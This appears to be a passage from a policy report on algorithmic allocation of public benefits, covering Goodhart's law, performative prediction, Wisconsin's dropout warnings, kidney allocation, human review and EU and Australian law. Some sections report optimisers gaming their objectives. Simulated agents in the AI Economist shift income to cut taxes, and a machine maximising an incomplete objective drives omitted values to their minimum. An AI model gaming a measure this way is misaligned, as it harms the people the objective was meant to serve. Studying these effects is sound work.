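
Placements look like a sensible target because good schemes tend to have a lot of them. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the warning that such links weaken once people rely on them. In the original wording, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), an announcement of that work by an AI safety institute, names four ways this can happen:

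| Variant | What goes wrong | In a job scheme | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest. | The provider with the best placement rate had an unusually good year. | More years of data |
| Extremal | A link that holds in the normal range breaks outside it. | One meeting a week with an adviser helps, but ten leave no time to look for work. | A limit on how far the measure can move |
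| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other. | Motivated people attend more interviews, so forcing everyone to attend more adds few jobs. | An experiment |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure. | A provider signs up people who were about to find work anyway. | Audits, and a measure that is harder to game |

The regressional variant is the mildest. If half of the variation in providers' placement rates is luck, a provider that scores 20 points above average is probably about 10 points better than average. It is still a good choice, but the office will be disappointed if it expects the full 20 points. The adversarial variant can get worse each year as providers learn what is rewarded. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) argues that any metric causes some distortion, so an agency should expect to revise its target.

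### When an objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a machine keeps improving an objective that omits some of the things people value. Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the software to maximise the other two.

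Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero. The software might then take the site through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total the software maximises | Total the designers value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
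| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The real total rises at first, then falls below where it began, but anyone who watches only the software's total sees steady progress. The last improvement of 0.14 in the software's total comes with a loss of 1.86 for the designers.

#### The theorem

The general result rests on four assumptions:

- People value L features of the world, s₁ to s_L, and their utility U(s) rises whenever any feature rises.
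- Resources are limited. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and C also rises with every feature, so more of one thing eventually means less of another.
- Each feature i has a lowest possible level, bᵢ.
- The machine has a fixed objective that depends on only J of the features, where J < L, and pushes it as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state s*, then every omitted feature k is at its minimum, sₖ* = bₖ. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an included feature, so the state would not be final.

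A feature can sit at its minimum without disaster, as diversity does in the table. The main theorem covers worse cases. Choose any level of utility u, however low. If at least one omitted feature can fall far enough, then as time t goes on:

lim inf U(s(t)) ≤ u

Utility eventually drops to u or lower, or keeps coming arbitrarily close to it. This happens with every incomplete objective exactly when the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every u. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition, because the hundredth unit of revenue is worth less than the last unit of well-being given up to get it.

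#### When it does not apply

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid this result. If the machine holds every omitted feature constant, each gain in its objective is a real gain, but somebody has to know which features those are. A law that keeps an omitted feature from falling below a floor also limits the loss.

People can also update the objective at regular reviews. Each time, they would list the features where a unit of resources would currently do the most good, and the machine would improve those until the next review. This guarantees progress as long as the machine wastes nothing and changes the world little between reviews. If the machine can be wasteful, it could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to turn it off at once.

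Most allocation systems are far from the limit that the theorem describes. A program that fills 100 places can choose the wrong people, but it cannot raise their placement rate indefinitely. The theorem applies better to the agency that runs the program. If managers spend ten years moving staff from work that doesn't count toward the target to work that does, the agency may move from the middle row of the table to the last.

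### When people respond to predictions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out people who change their behaviour because of the system. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they predict. Some are self-fulfilling. For example, a bank that charges risky customers more interest makes them more likely to default. Others are self-negating, as when a navigation app sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it becomes the slowest. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review with the same main title, point out that economists had long studied such effects while machine learning researchers ignored them.

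A benefits office that publishes its expected waiting time has the same problem, since people stay away when they expect a long wait. Suppose the real wait, in minutes, is 60 minus half the published wait. If the office publishes 60, people wait 30. If it corrects the figure to 30, they wait 45. Further corrections give 37.5, then 41.25, and the figure settles at 40, where the published wait equals the real one. Suppose instead that people reacted more strongly, so that the real wait was 100 minus one and a half times the published wait. If the office published 50 and then corrected the figure to match each new wait, people would wait 25, then 62.5, then about 6, and the figure would never settle.

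In general, let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the data that appear once an agency uses it. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data D. There are two natural goals:

- A *stable* model θ_S has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) of all models θ. Retraining on the data it produced would not change it.
- An *optimal* model θ_O has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)). Each candidate is judged on the data it would itself produce.

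Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a model can be stable without being optimal, and the other way round. Repeated retraining often finds a stable model if people respond smoothly enough. Finding an optimal one is harder, because the agency has to know how people would respond to models it has never used.

Both goals concern accuracy, which may not be what the public needs. If the first waiting-time formula held at every level, publishing 80 minutes would cut the real wait to 20, so a false prediction would produce a better result than a true one, at least until people stopped believing it. High accuracy can also reflect a bad result. A school's predictions of which pupils will fail will be very accurate if it then gives up on those pupils, and will appear wrong if it rescues them.

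### A well-meant rule that harms people later

In 2018, Lydia Liu and colleagues showed that a rule meant to treat groups equally can leave the disadvantaged group worse off. Their example is lending, and a simplified version shows how it works. A bank gains 1 when a customer repays a loan and loses 4 when one defaults, so it lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 0.8. Each customer's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. With a repayment probability of p, the expected change in the score is:

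75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

The average change in a borrower's score is positive when p, the chance of repayment, is above two-thirds. Suppose a regulator orders the bank to approve the same share of applicants from a rich group and a poor one, and the bank complies by lending to more people in the poor group. This meets the target however likely the extra borrowers are to repay. If they have a 0.7 chance of repaying, their scores rise by 7.5 points on average, and the rule helps people the bank would have refused. If they have a 0.5 chance, their scores fall by 37.5 points on average, which makes their next loan harder to get.

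Liu and colleagues found that such rules could improve scores, leave them unchanged or lower them, depending on the groups and the rule, so the example doesn't show that they usually do harm. The model also follows borrowers for only one step, and leaves out what they did with the money and the fact that people who never get a loan cannot build a record. If a default lowered a score by 75 points instead of 150, the scores of the extra borrowers with a 0.5 chance of repaying would not change on average, so a regulator might do better to change the penalty than to drop the rule.

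### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, the US state of Wisconsin ran a system that scored pupils on their chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil and their school to label them low, moderate or high risk, so that schools could help those most likely to drop out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the system's predictions for roughly 215,000 pupils with what happened to them.

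The system sorted pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, but pupils with higher scores did graduate more often. The underestimate was larger for White pupils. Among pupils with an 80% chance of graduating, White pupils scored around 0.35 and others close to 0.6, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached White pupils before others with the same chance of graduating.

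To find out whether the labels helped anyone, the researchers compared pupils just above and below the line between moderate and high risk. The state drew that line at 0.785, after adding a small margin to each score. Pupils close to the line were nearly identical except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates there is probably due to how schools responded to the label.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval |
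|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A gain of nearly five points would be impressive, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The method measures only the effect of a label on pupils near the line, so it would miss any benefit that the system brought to a whole school. An earlier randomised trial of such systems covered 73 whole schools, with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, it found slightly less chronic absence but no change in suspensions or low grades.

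One likely reason is that warning a school about a pupil does not by itself help the pupil. The state advised schools to start with high-risk pupils, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state did not prescribe what to do for them, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. The label may also have harmed pupils. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former pupil who thought her schools had probably considered her high-risk said of the system, "you're not even giving them a chance".

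Perdomo and colleagues' deeper explanation is that dropping out in Wisconsin depends heavily on where a pupil goes to school. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Within a single school, test scores and other individual facts add little to the prediction. The researchers therefore argue that the state could have chosen pupils for help using only information about schools and districts, and raised graduation by at least as much. This assumes that help works equally well for every pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If it works best for the pupils at greatest risk, individual scores are more useful. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places with a different pattern of segregation, such as New York City.

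### Better data, more places or better help

Wisconsin's experience suggests that an agency should ask what else it could buy with the money it spends on prediction. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, provide a way to answer. They write V(D, u, α) for the most good that any rule can do with data D, a measure of benefit u and places for a share α of the population. An agency can then calculate how much V would rise if it spent a little more on each. At the best mix, the last dollar buys the same improvement everywhere:

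(gain from one more place) / (gain from one more survey) = (cost of a place) / (cost of a survey)

They applied this to a simulated cash programme, using survey data on 4,694 households in Ethiopia. Surveying a household costs about $13, and each transfer is $100. The programme starts with data on 20% of households and enough money for transfers to 5%. If the aim is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, an extra transfer does far more good than an extra survey but costs nearly eight times as much. These differences cancel out, so the starting balance between surveys and transfers is about right.

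With a different measure of benefit, the advice changes. Economists often assume that money matters more to poorer people, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use a standard formula in which a household that lives on w and receives b gains:

½ × [1/w² − 1/(w + b)²]

By this formula, $100 is worth about seven times as much to a household that lives on $500 a year as to one that lives on $1,000. If the agency instead counts the poor households it reaches, the two are equal, and finding the poorer one has no extra value. Under the formula it does, so the agency should spend much of its early budget on data. Both measures favour the poor, and an official might choose between them without much thought.

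The size of the transfer also matters. With data coverage fixed at 20%, the best plan on a small budget is to make larger payments to fewer people. Above a certain budget, the best plan switches abruptly to smaller payments for many. This abrupt switch disappears when the agency can also buy more data.

In a second study, of German jobseekers, most of the value of prediction came from records of people's past dealings with the employment agency, and a simple rule based on those records would capture nearly all of it. But the study measures how many people at risk of long-term unemployment the agency reaches, not how much reaching them helps, so it could favour the wrong group for the same reason as the job scheme. Individual data are sometimes well worth obtaining. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a study of eviction prevention in which choosing individual households worked much better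 than choosing neighbourhoods.

### Programs that search for policies

A program can search through thousands of policies in a simulated society instead of testing one at a time. Two projects made this idea well known in 2022. In the AI Economist, from the software company Salesforce, simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses while another program set their taxes. Both the workers and the program learned by trial and error. In that world, the program's taxes balanced equality and productivity better than standard formulas did. The workers also learned to lower their tax bills by shifting income between periods, an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

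In DeepMind's Democratic AI study, groups of four real people received unequal sums and chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew before a program divided it. The researchers trained the program to win the players' votes, and a majority preferred its method to several familiar alternatives, including equal shares. Its method rewarded people for giving a large part of what they had, even if the amount was small.

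Neither project tested a real tax or benefit. A search finds the policy that scores best in the simulation, but that policy may score well because of an error in the simulation. Using language models in place of simple simulated workers makes the workers more lifelike but introduces other distortions. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) notes that groups of simulated people tend towards agreement where real people would keep disagreeing. It also found that a single prompt with concrete precedents predicted policy results better than a team of agents did.

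### Whether language models can foresee effects

The best recent evidence comes from experiments whose results the models could not have read. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of the results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%.

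For an outcome that 80% of people achieve, such as finishing school, the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. The median error is therefore about 2 percentage points, and the average error, 0.098 standard deviations, is about 4. Part of that error is chance variation in the trials themselves. Forecasts this accurate can help an agency choose which of ten schemes to try, but they could not show whether Wisconsin's labels raised graduation by five points or not at all.

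Vivalt could use only studies with detailed plans and results that matched them, and these may be the easiest to forecast. The models also answered questions only about outcomes that researchers had already decided to measure, and forecasting the size of such an effect is easier than thinking of a downstream consequence that nobody has listed.

Simulating individual people seems to work less well than forecasting the result directly. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but overstated them. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology puts the overstatement at a factor of about two. The predictions are good enough to rank messages, but an agency that budgeted with the raw figures would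 expect about twice the real benefit.

The results were much worse when the outcome was behaviour in a particular place. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, simulated two trials that encouraged people in Ghana and Sweden to get vaccinated against Covid-19. Without data from the trials, some models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a payment of about 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points in the part of the trial used for testing, while four models trained on related studies estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Training models on a small pilot corrected their estimates of the overall rates, but the models then reproduced the pilot's chance errors. The study used GPT-4o and fairly small open models, so it is better evidence about the method than about what the best models of late 2026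 can do.

Predicting people's behaviour is also easier than predicting how a policy will change it. *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (2026) describes a model that predicts which flexible workers in China will join a pension scheme, but leaves systematic tests of changes to the scheme for future work.

Surprising effects are a harder test. When a group of day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published findings, including this one. Together the models got the day-care case right 39% of the time, although GPT-5.2 got 96% of its answers right across all the findings. The paper used well-known studies that were probably in the training data, so even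 GPT-5.2's high score is weak evidence that it can predict such effects.

### Four kinds of test

An agency can test a system in several ways, and each can miss something that another would catch.

| Test | What it shows best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Who would gain or lose under many rules and budgets | Responses that nobody put into the simulation |
| Pilot | Practical failures, such as letters people misunderstand | The size of the effect |
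| Randomised trial | Whether the system caused a change, and for whom | Later effects, and effects on people outside the trial |
| Monitoring | Gaming, drift and slow harm | Causes, unless chance decides some cases |

Simulation can come first because it takes few resources, and it can rule out a target before anyone is affected. The table that opens this section is a very small simulation, and it is enough to reject a count of participants' placements as a target.

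A pilot is a poor guide to the size of an effect. In the Ghanaian vaccination trial, a fifth of the data served as a pilot, in which the larger cash payment appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points. The main test sample showed a rise of 11.2 points. Pilots are better at exposing problems that earlier tests missed. Amsterdam's pilot, for example, revealed that the bias in its welfare model had changed direction.

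The smaller the effect, the larger a trial has to be to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the job scheme's benefit at the usual 5% significance level, the office would need about 900 people with a place and 900 without in group one, where the rate rises from 80% to 85%. In group two, where it rises from 20% to 50%, the office would need about 36 of each. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a way to use language models' predictions to make a trial's estimate more precise without biasing it. In the Swedish trial, Batistoni and colleagues gained as much precision as they would have by adding 15% more participants, though a simple regression on four survey questions did nearly as well.

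Even a large trial can mislead if participants affect the people they are compared with. Suppose 100 participants and 100 other people compete for 100 vacancies. Without the scheme, each group would get 50 of the jobs. With it, the participants get 60 and the others get 40. The trial would show a benefit of 20 percentage points, even though the total number of people in work hasn't changed. To detect this, the office would have to offer the scheme in randomly chosen towns and compare overall employment there with overall employment in the other towns.

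Monitoring has to continue for as long as the system runs, because people keep adapting to it. Results after launch led US transplant officials to give patients with type O blood more points in the lung score. Records of participants alone are not enough, since they would have shown only the job scheme's 85% success rate. The office could fill 90 places by score and the other 10 by lottery among the remaining applicants, then compare the lottery's winners with its losers. It should also decide in advance to measure some outcomes the target leaves out, such as whether people still have the job a year later and what happened to applicants who didn't get a place.

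### A fuller objective or less optimisation

If a target leaves out something important, the obvious remedy is to add it. When the makers of the American health software added predicted health to a target based on cost, most of the disparity between Black and White patients disappeared. Leaving something out gives it a weight of zero, so that isn't a neutral choice either.

The opposing view is that no list will ever be complete. Some things, like a pupil's confidence, have no good measure. Each addition also needs a weight, which people will dispute, and creates another number that someone can manipulate. On this view, an agency should limit how strongly the system optimises for its targets and leave the rest to people, who can notice things nobody thought to list.

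The website example allows a rough comparison. The best possible total was 20, and maximising two of the four quantities ended at 14.1. These are the results of other approaches:

| Approach | Final total |
|---|---|
| Maximise one quantity | 10.0 |
| Maximise two | 14.1 |
| Maximise three | 17.3 |
| Maximise two, but keep the others at 3 or more | 18.8 |
| Maximise two, but keep the others at 4 or more | 19.7 |
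| Maximise two, but keep the others at 6 or more | 19.5 |

Adding a third quantity to the objective helps, even though the objective is still incomplete. Setting a floor under the omitted quantities helps more, and the floor doesn't have to be precise. Floors are also easier to measure against, because people only have to tell whether diversity has fallen below an acceptable level, not how much one more unit of it is worth in revenue. The figures come from an example in which all four quantities matter equally, so they illustrate how floors can work, not how much a real agency would gain from them. A floor set too high could prevent most of the improvement that the system was built to deliver.

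The doctors' small effect in the health programme suggests that human judgement on individual cases is a weaker protection than either side of this argument tends to assume. People are more useful if they review the objective itself, using evidence about what it leaves out, and do so often enough to keep up with the changes it causes. For the job scheme, the office could aim for the largest number of extra people in work, reserve a minimum share of places for each group, and set a date to reconsider both once it knows how many participants have kept their jobs for a year.

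## Deciding who settles the values and who corrects mistakes

Someone has to choose whether the job scheme counts how many participants it places in work or how many more people are in work because of it. A minister, the employment office, the company that writes the software or the developer of the underlying AI model could end up making that choice, sometimes without noticing.

### Who makes the choices

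A legislature has the best claim to decide whose need comes first because it debates in public and voters can remove its members. But statutes rarely settle the details, such as whether a loan counts as income. Legislators also approve things they have not examined and may take years to correct a mistake.

The agency usually decides what the rules leave open. Its staff know the claimants and the records, and can change a bad cut-off in a week. But the agency also has a budget to protect, so it may prefer whichever reading of a rule lets it pay out less.

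Contractors decide whatever the agency's specification leaves open. They often have skills the agency lacks, and may have built similar systems elsewhere. But claimants have no say over them, and an agency that relies on a contractor to understand its own system may struggle to change it. Conditions like Colorado's question about beggars can therefore enter a system unnoticed.

A model developer knows least about any particular scheme but can affect many at once. It can do more testing than a council can. Its training choices influence how a model interprets phrases such as "where appropriate", unless the agency writes its own policy into the instructions.

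Under Australia's drafting guidance, one person should be answerable for all of this. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises officials preparing new laws that a system can make decisions under a law only if that law expressly authorises it to. The law should also nominate someone by post, usually a minister or the head of an agency, who legally counts as having made every decision the system makes. Claimants then know who is responsible, although that person may not have looked at any of the cases.

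#### Leaving technical settings to experts

Many people would leave the technical settings to experts. The shape of an urgency curve means little to someone who has not seen the simulations, and people at a public meeting could unintentionally choose one that leads to more deaths.

A technical setting can also be a moral one. *Allocation of Indivisible Life-Saving Goods With Both Intrinsic and Relational Quality* (Weimer and Wilk, 2016) describes the challenges of sharing out scarce life-saving goods as "analytically complex and morally laden". The five-year limit in the UK liver score moved older patients ahead of younger ones, though it looks like a statistical convenience. Experts can also misjudge the consequences, as happened when the US lung simulations wrongly predicted outcomes for patients with type O blood.

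The test suggested earlier for the council's analysts offers a way to divide the work. Experts can choose between settings that select nearly the same people and leave the other choices to people who answer to voters. This works only if the experts disclose the settings they rejected.

### Ten years of redesigning kidney allocation

The best-documented attempt to involve the public is the redesign of the US system for offering donated kidneys, which the scholar David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code*. According to the book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, a group of patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates worked on the new system between 2004 and 2014.

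The old system allocated kidneys mostly by time on the waiting list. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), an account of a talk by Robinson, the system sometimes gave a young donor's kidney to an older patient who had few years to live. It also gave elderly donors' kidneys to young patients, who often needed another transplant later.

Early plans aimed to maximise the years of life gained from kidney transplants. A 2008 proposal would have done so by putting younger patients ahead of older ones across the board. The organisers dropped it and tried a compromise in which the fifth of kidneys expected to last longest would go to the fifth of patients expected to live longest. For the rest, donor and recipient could be no more than 15 years apart in age.

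The federal government objected that such explicit use of age violated the Age Discrimination Act. A patient with polycystic kidney disease raised another objection, one that survival statistics would not have revealed. Healthy habits had kept the patient's kidneys working longer, so the patient reached the waiting list at an older age and would now rank lower because of it.

The system that began in December 2014 kept the first part of the compromise and dropped the age-matching. The best fifth of kidneys go first to the adults with the longest expected survival, estimated from age, time on dialysis, diabetes and previous transplants. Most other kidneys go largely by waiting time. (Stanford HAI's summary differs, describing waiting time as the basis for the best fifth.)

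The new rules also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helped people whose doctors had been slow to put them on the list. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that transplant rates rose by 19% for Black patients and 13% for Hispanic patients in roughly the first ten months. Some of that rise may have been temporary, because everyone with uncounted years of dialysis moved up at the same time.

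#### What the process missed

It is hard to say how much of this the public achieved. Patients' objections supported the change of direction, but the government's legal objection would probably have ended the age-matching anyway. Robinson concludes that public input was critical but that legal and political authorities set its limits.

People without access to experts were at a disadvantage. The documents were public, but Robinson found that a few minutes' conversation with insiders explained things the documents had not. People who needed a transplant but whose doctors had never referred them for one were even less likely to take part.

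The debate also focused more on fairness between ages and races than on the boundaries between donation areas. Waiting times could be 20 times longer in one area than in another. Geography became a major issue after Miriam Holman, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung transplant, sued over similar boundaries in 2017.

Deliberation also had a drawback, because the old rules stayed in force for ten years while people argued about their replacement. A later exercise on kidneys was much faster. OPTN (2022) reports that 431 people compared priorities two at a time over eight weeks, as others had done for lungs, and that a committee would then choose which scenarios to model. But people comparing items on a fixed list have less chance to do what the patient with polycystic kidney disease did and raise a new problem.

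### Letting stakeholders' models vote

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) gave participants more direct control in *WeBuildAI*. They worked with a charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that feed people. Sending a donation to the nearest organisation saves the volunteer's time, but one further away may serve a poorer neighbourhood.

The method has four steps:

1. Each participant chooses between pairs of imaginary deliveries, and a program learns which factors matter to that person. Participants can also write their own scoring rules.
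2. The participant picks the model that better represents their views.
3. When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients.
4. A voting rule called the Borda count gives each recipient points for its place in each ranking, and the totals produce a final order.

Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. The researchers found that the method improved both the fairness of the process and the distribution of food, and revealed inconsistencies in how the charity had been making decisions.

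The voting rule involves a value judgement of its own. Suppose five models rank three food pantries, with two points for first place and one for second:

| Ranking | Models | Points for X | Points for Y | Points for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Y, Z, X | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Y gets the food, although three of the five models rank X above Y. If Z closes and the models rank only X and Y, X wins by three points to two. Z had no chance of winning, but its presence changed the result, which breaks the second of Arrow's conditions. The Borda count can still be a reasonable choice, because it reflects how low the other two models rank X.

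The organisers also had to decide how much each group's votes should count. They asked the participants, who gave the most weight to the charity's staff. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations all took part, but the people who eat the food were represented only by the recipient organisations. The same gap would be more serious in a public benefit scheme, where charities and caseworkers may want different things from claimants.

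### Whether people correct a machine's mistakes

However an agency chooses its values, the system will make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is human review. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated it with simulated flight tasks in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed more of the events that the aid did not flag than participants without an aid did. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

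In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict what criminal defendants would do before trial. People who saw a risk score made worse predictions than the score alone, and could not judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the score's. Seeing the score also led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for White ones.

People may be deferring to advice in general rather than to machines in particular. In three Dutch experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants the same prediction and attributed it either to an algorithm or to a human expert. Participants, including 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment, did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. An agency that replaces an algorithm's advice with a consultant's may therefore not reduce deference.

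The most encouraging evidence comes from a child protection hotline whose software had displayed some wrong risk scores (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information from the calls, which participants in most laboratory experiments would not have.

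#### The argument against relying on review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight and found that most of the evidence was against them. Green argues that people cannot reliably correct a system's errors, biases or inflexibility. Requiring them to do so can also give an agency false confidence to adopt a faulty system, and let the agency and its supplier blame the reviewer when the system fails.

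Green would instead require agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that any proposed human review works. The public would have a chance to examine the evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

One reply is that some reviewers do catch errors, as the hotline study shows. Another is that review has purposes besides accuracy, such as letting people answer an accusation of fraud. Neither reply justifies adding a reviewer without checking what difference it makes, and Green's proposal would still allow review that an agency can show to be effective.

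#### A system that nobody could override

Assessors in Australia's aged care scheme have been unable to override the results of its Integrated Assessment Tool since November 2025. The tool uses a rules-based algorithm to sort older people into funding levels, according to ANAO, the national auditor. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the government decided before its 2024–25 budget to remove the power to override. At a Senate hearing, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the point of the assessors was.

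The department argues that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. This is a serious argument, because if assessors can raise the funding of people they sympathise with, less is left for everyone else. But Aged Care Guide lists 132 reviews that changed or set aside a result and 92 that upheld one. People with doubtful results are more likely to ask for a review, so these figures do not give the tool's overall error rate.

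In October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct. The department cited 22,000 trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but the Ombudsman replied that those trials involved earlier versions of the tool. The Ombudsman wants the officials who make the formal decisions to be able to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests.

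The government plans a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027. In November, a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

#### When review reduces errors

Reviewers can introduce mistakes as well as correct them. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones but also wrongly change 4% of the correct ones:

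| Wrong before review | Caught | Newly wrong | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |

The same reviewers improve the bad system but make the good one slightly worse. In general, if e is the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers catch, and o the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change, review reduces the number of errors only when:

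e × c > (1 − e) × o

An agency can estimate c and o by mixing cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work. In the first row, reviewers do more good than harm only if they wrongly change fewer than about 3% of the correct decisions. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a destitute person is much worse than overpaying someone, the agency could let reviewers change decisions only in the claimant's favour.

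Reviewers are most likely to help when they have information the system lacks, as the hotline staff did. They also need the time and authority to act on it. An agency that counts every override against an official's performance discourages the work it hired that person to do. Reviewers should also learn later which of their changes were right, so that they can improve.

An individual review usually corrects only one case. If a reviewer finds that a program wrongly refused a widow, somebody else has to fix the program and look for other widows it wrongly refused. That person needs the power to suspend the system and reopen past decisions, including those that nobody appealed.

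### The law in December 2026

#### The European Union and Britain

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a social benefit. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, explains that an organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency will usually rely on a law, which must contain suitable safeguards. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

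Having an official approve every score is not enough to take a decision outside Article 22, because European data protection authorities require more than "a token review". In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a contractor that scores benefit claims could legally count as making the decisions, even if an official signs them.

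In February 2025, the court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they claim that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court has to consider the claim. Spain's order on BOSCO goes further by requiring disclosure of the program's code.

Britain, by contrast, has generally allowed significant automated decisions with safeguards since 5 February 2026, although stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records.

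The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, which it classes as high-risk. Suppliers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

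A 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that the technical standards were late. The first standard for high-risk systems appeared that month, and the rest were still in development. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of these systems and that the amendment only allowed more time.

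Agencies should also check whether their system counts as AI under the EU AI Act. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A simple income check could therefore fall outside the Act but still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies whatever technology is used.

#### Australia

Australia has no general law on automated government decisions. In 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended considering one, along with a body to audit such decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the government announced in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework.

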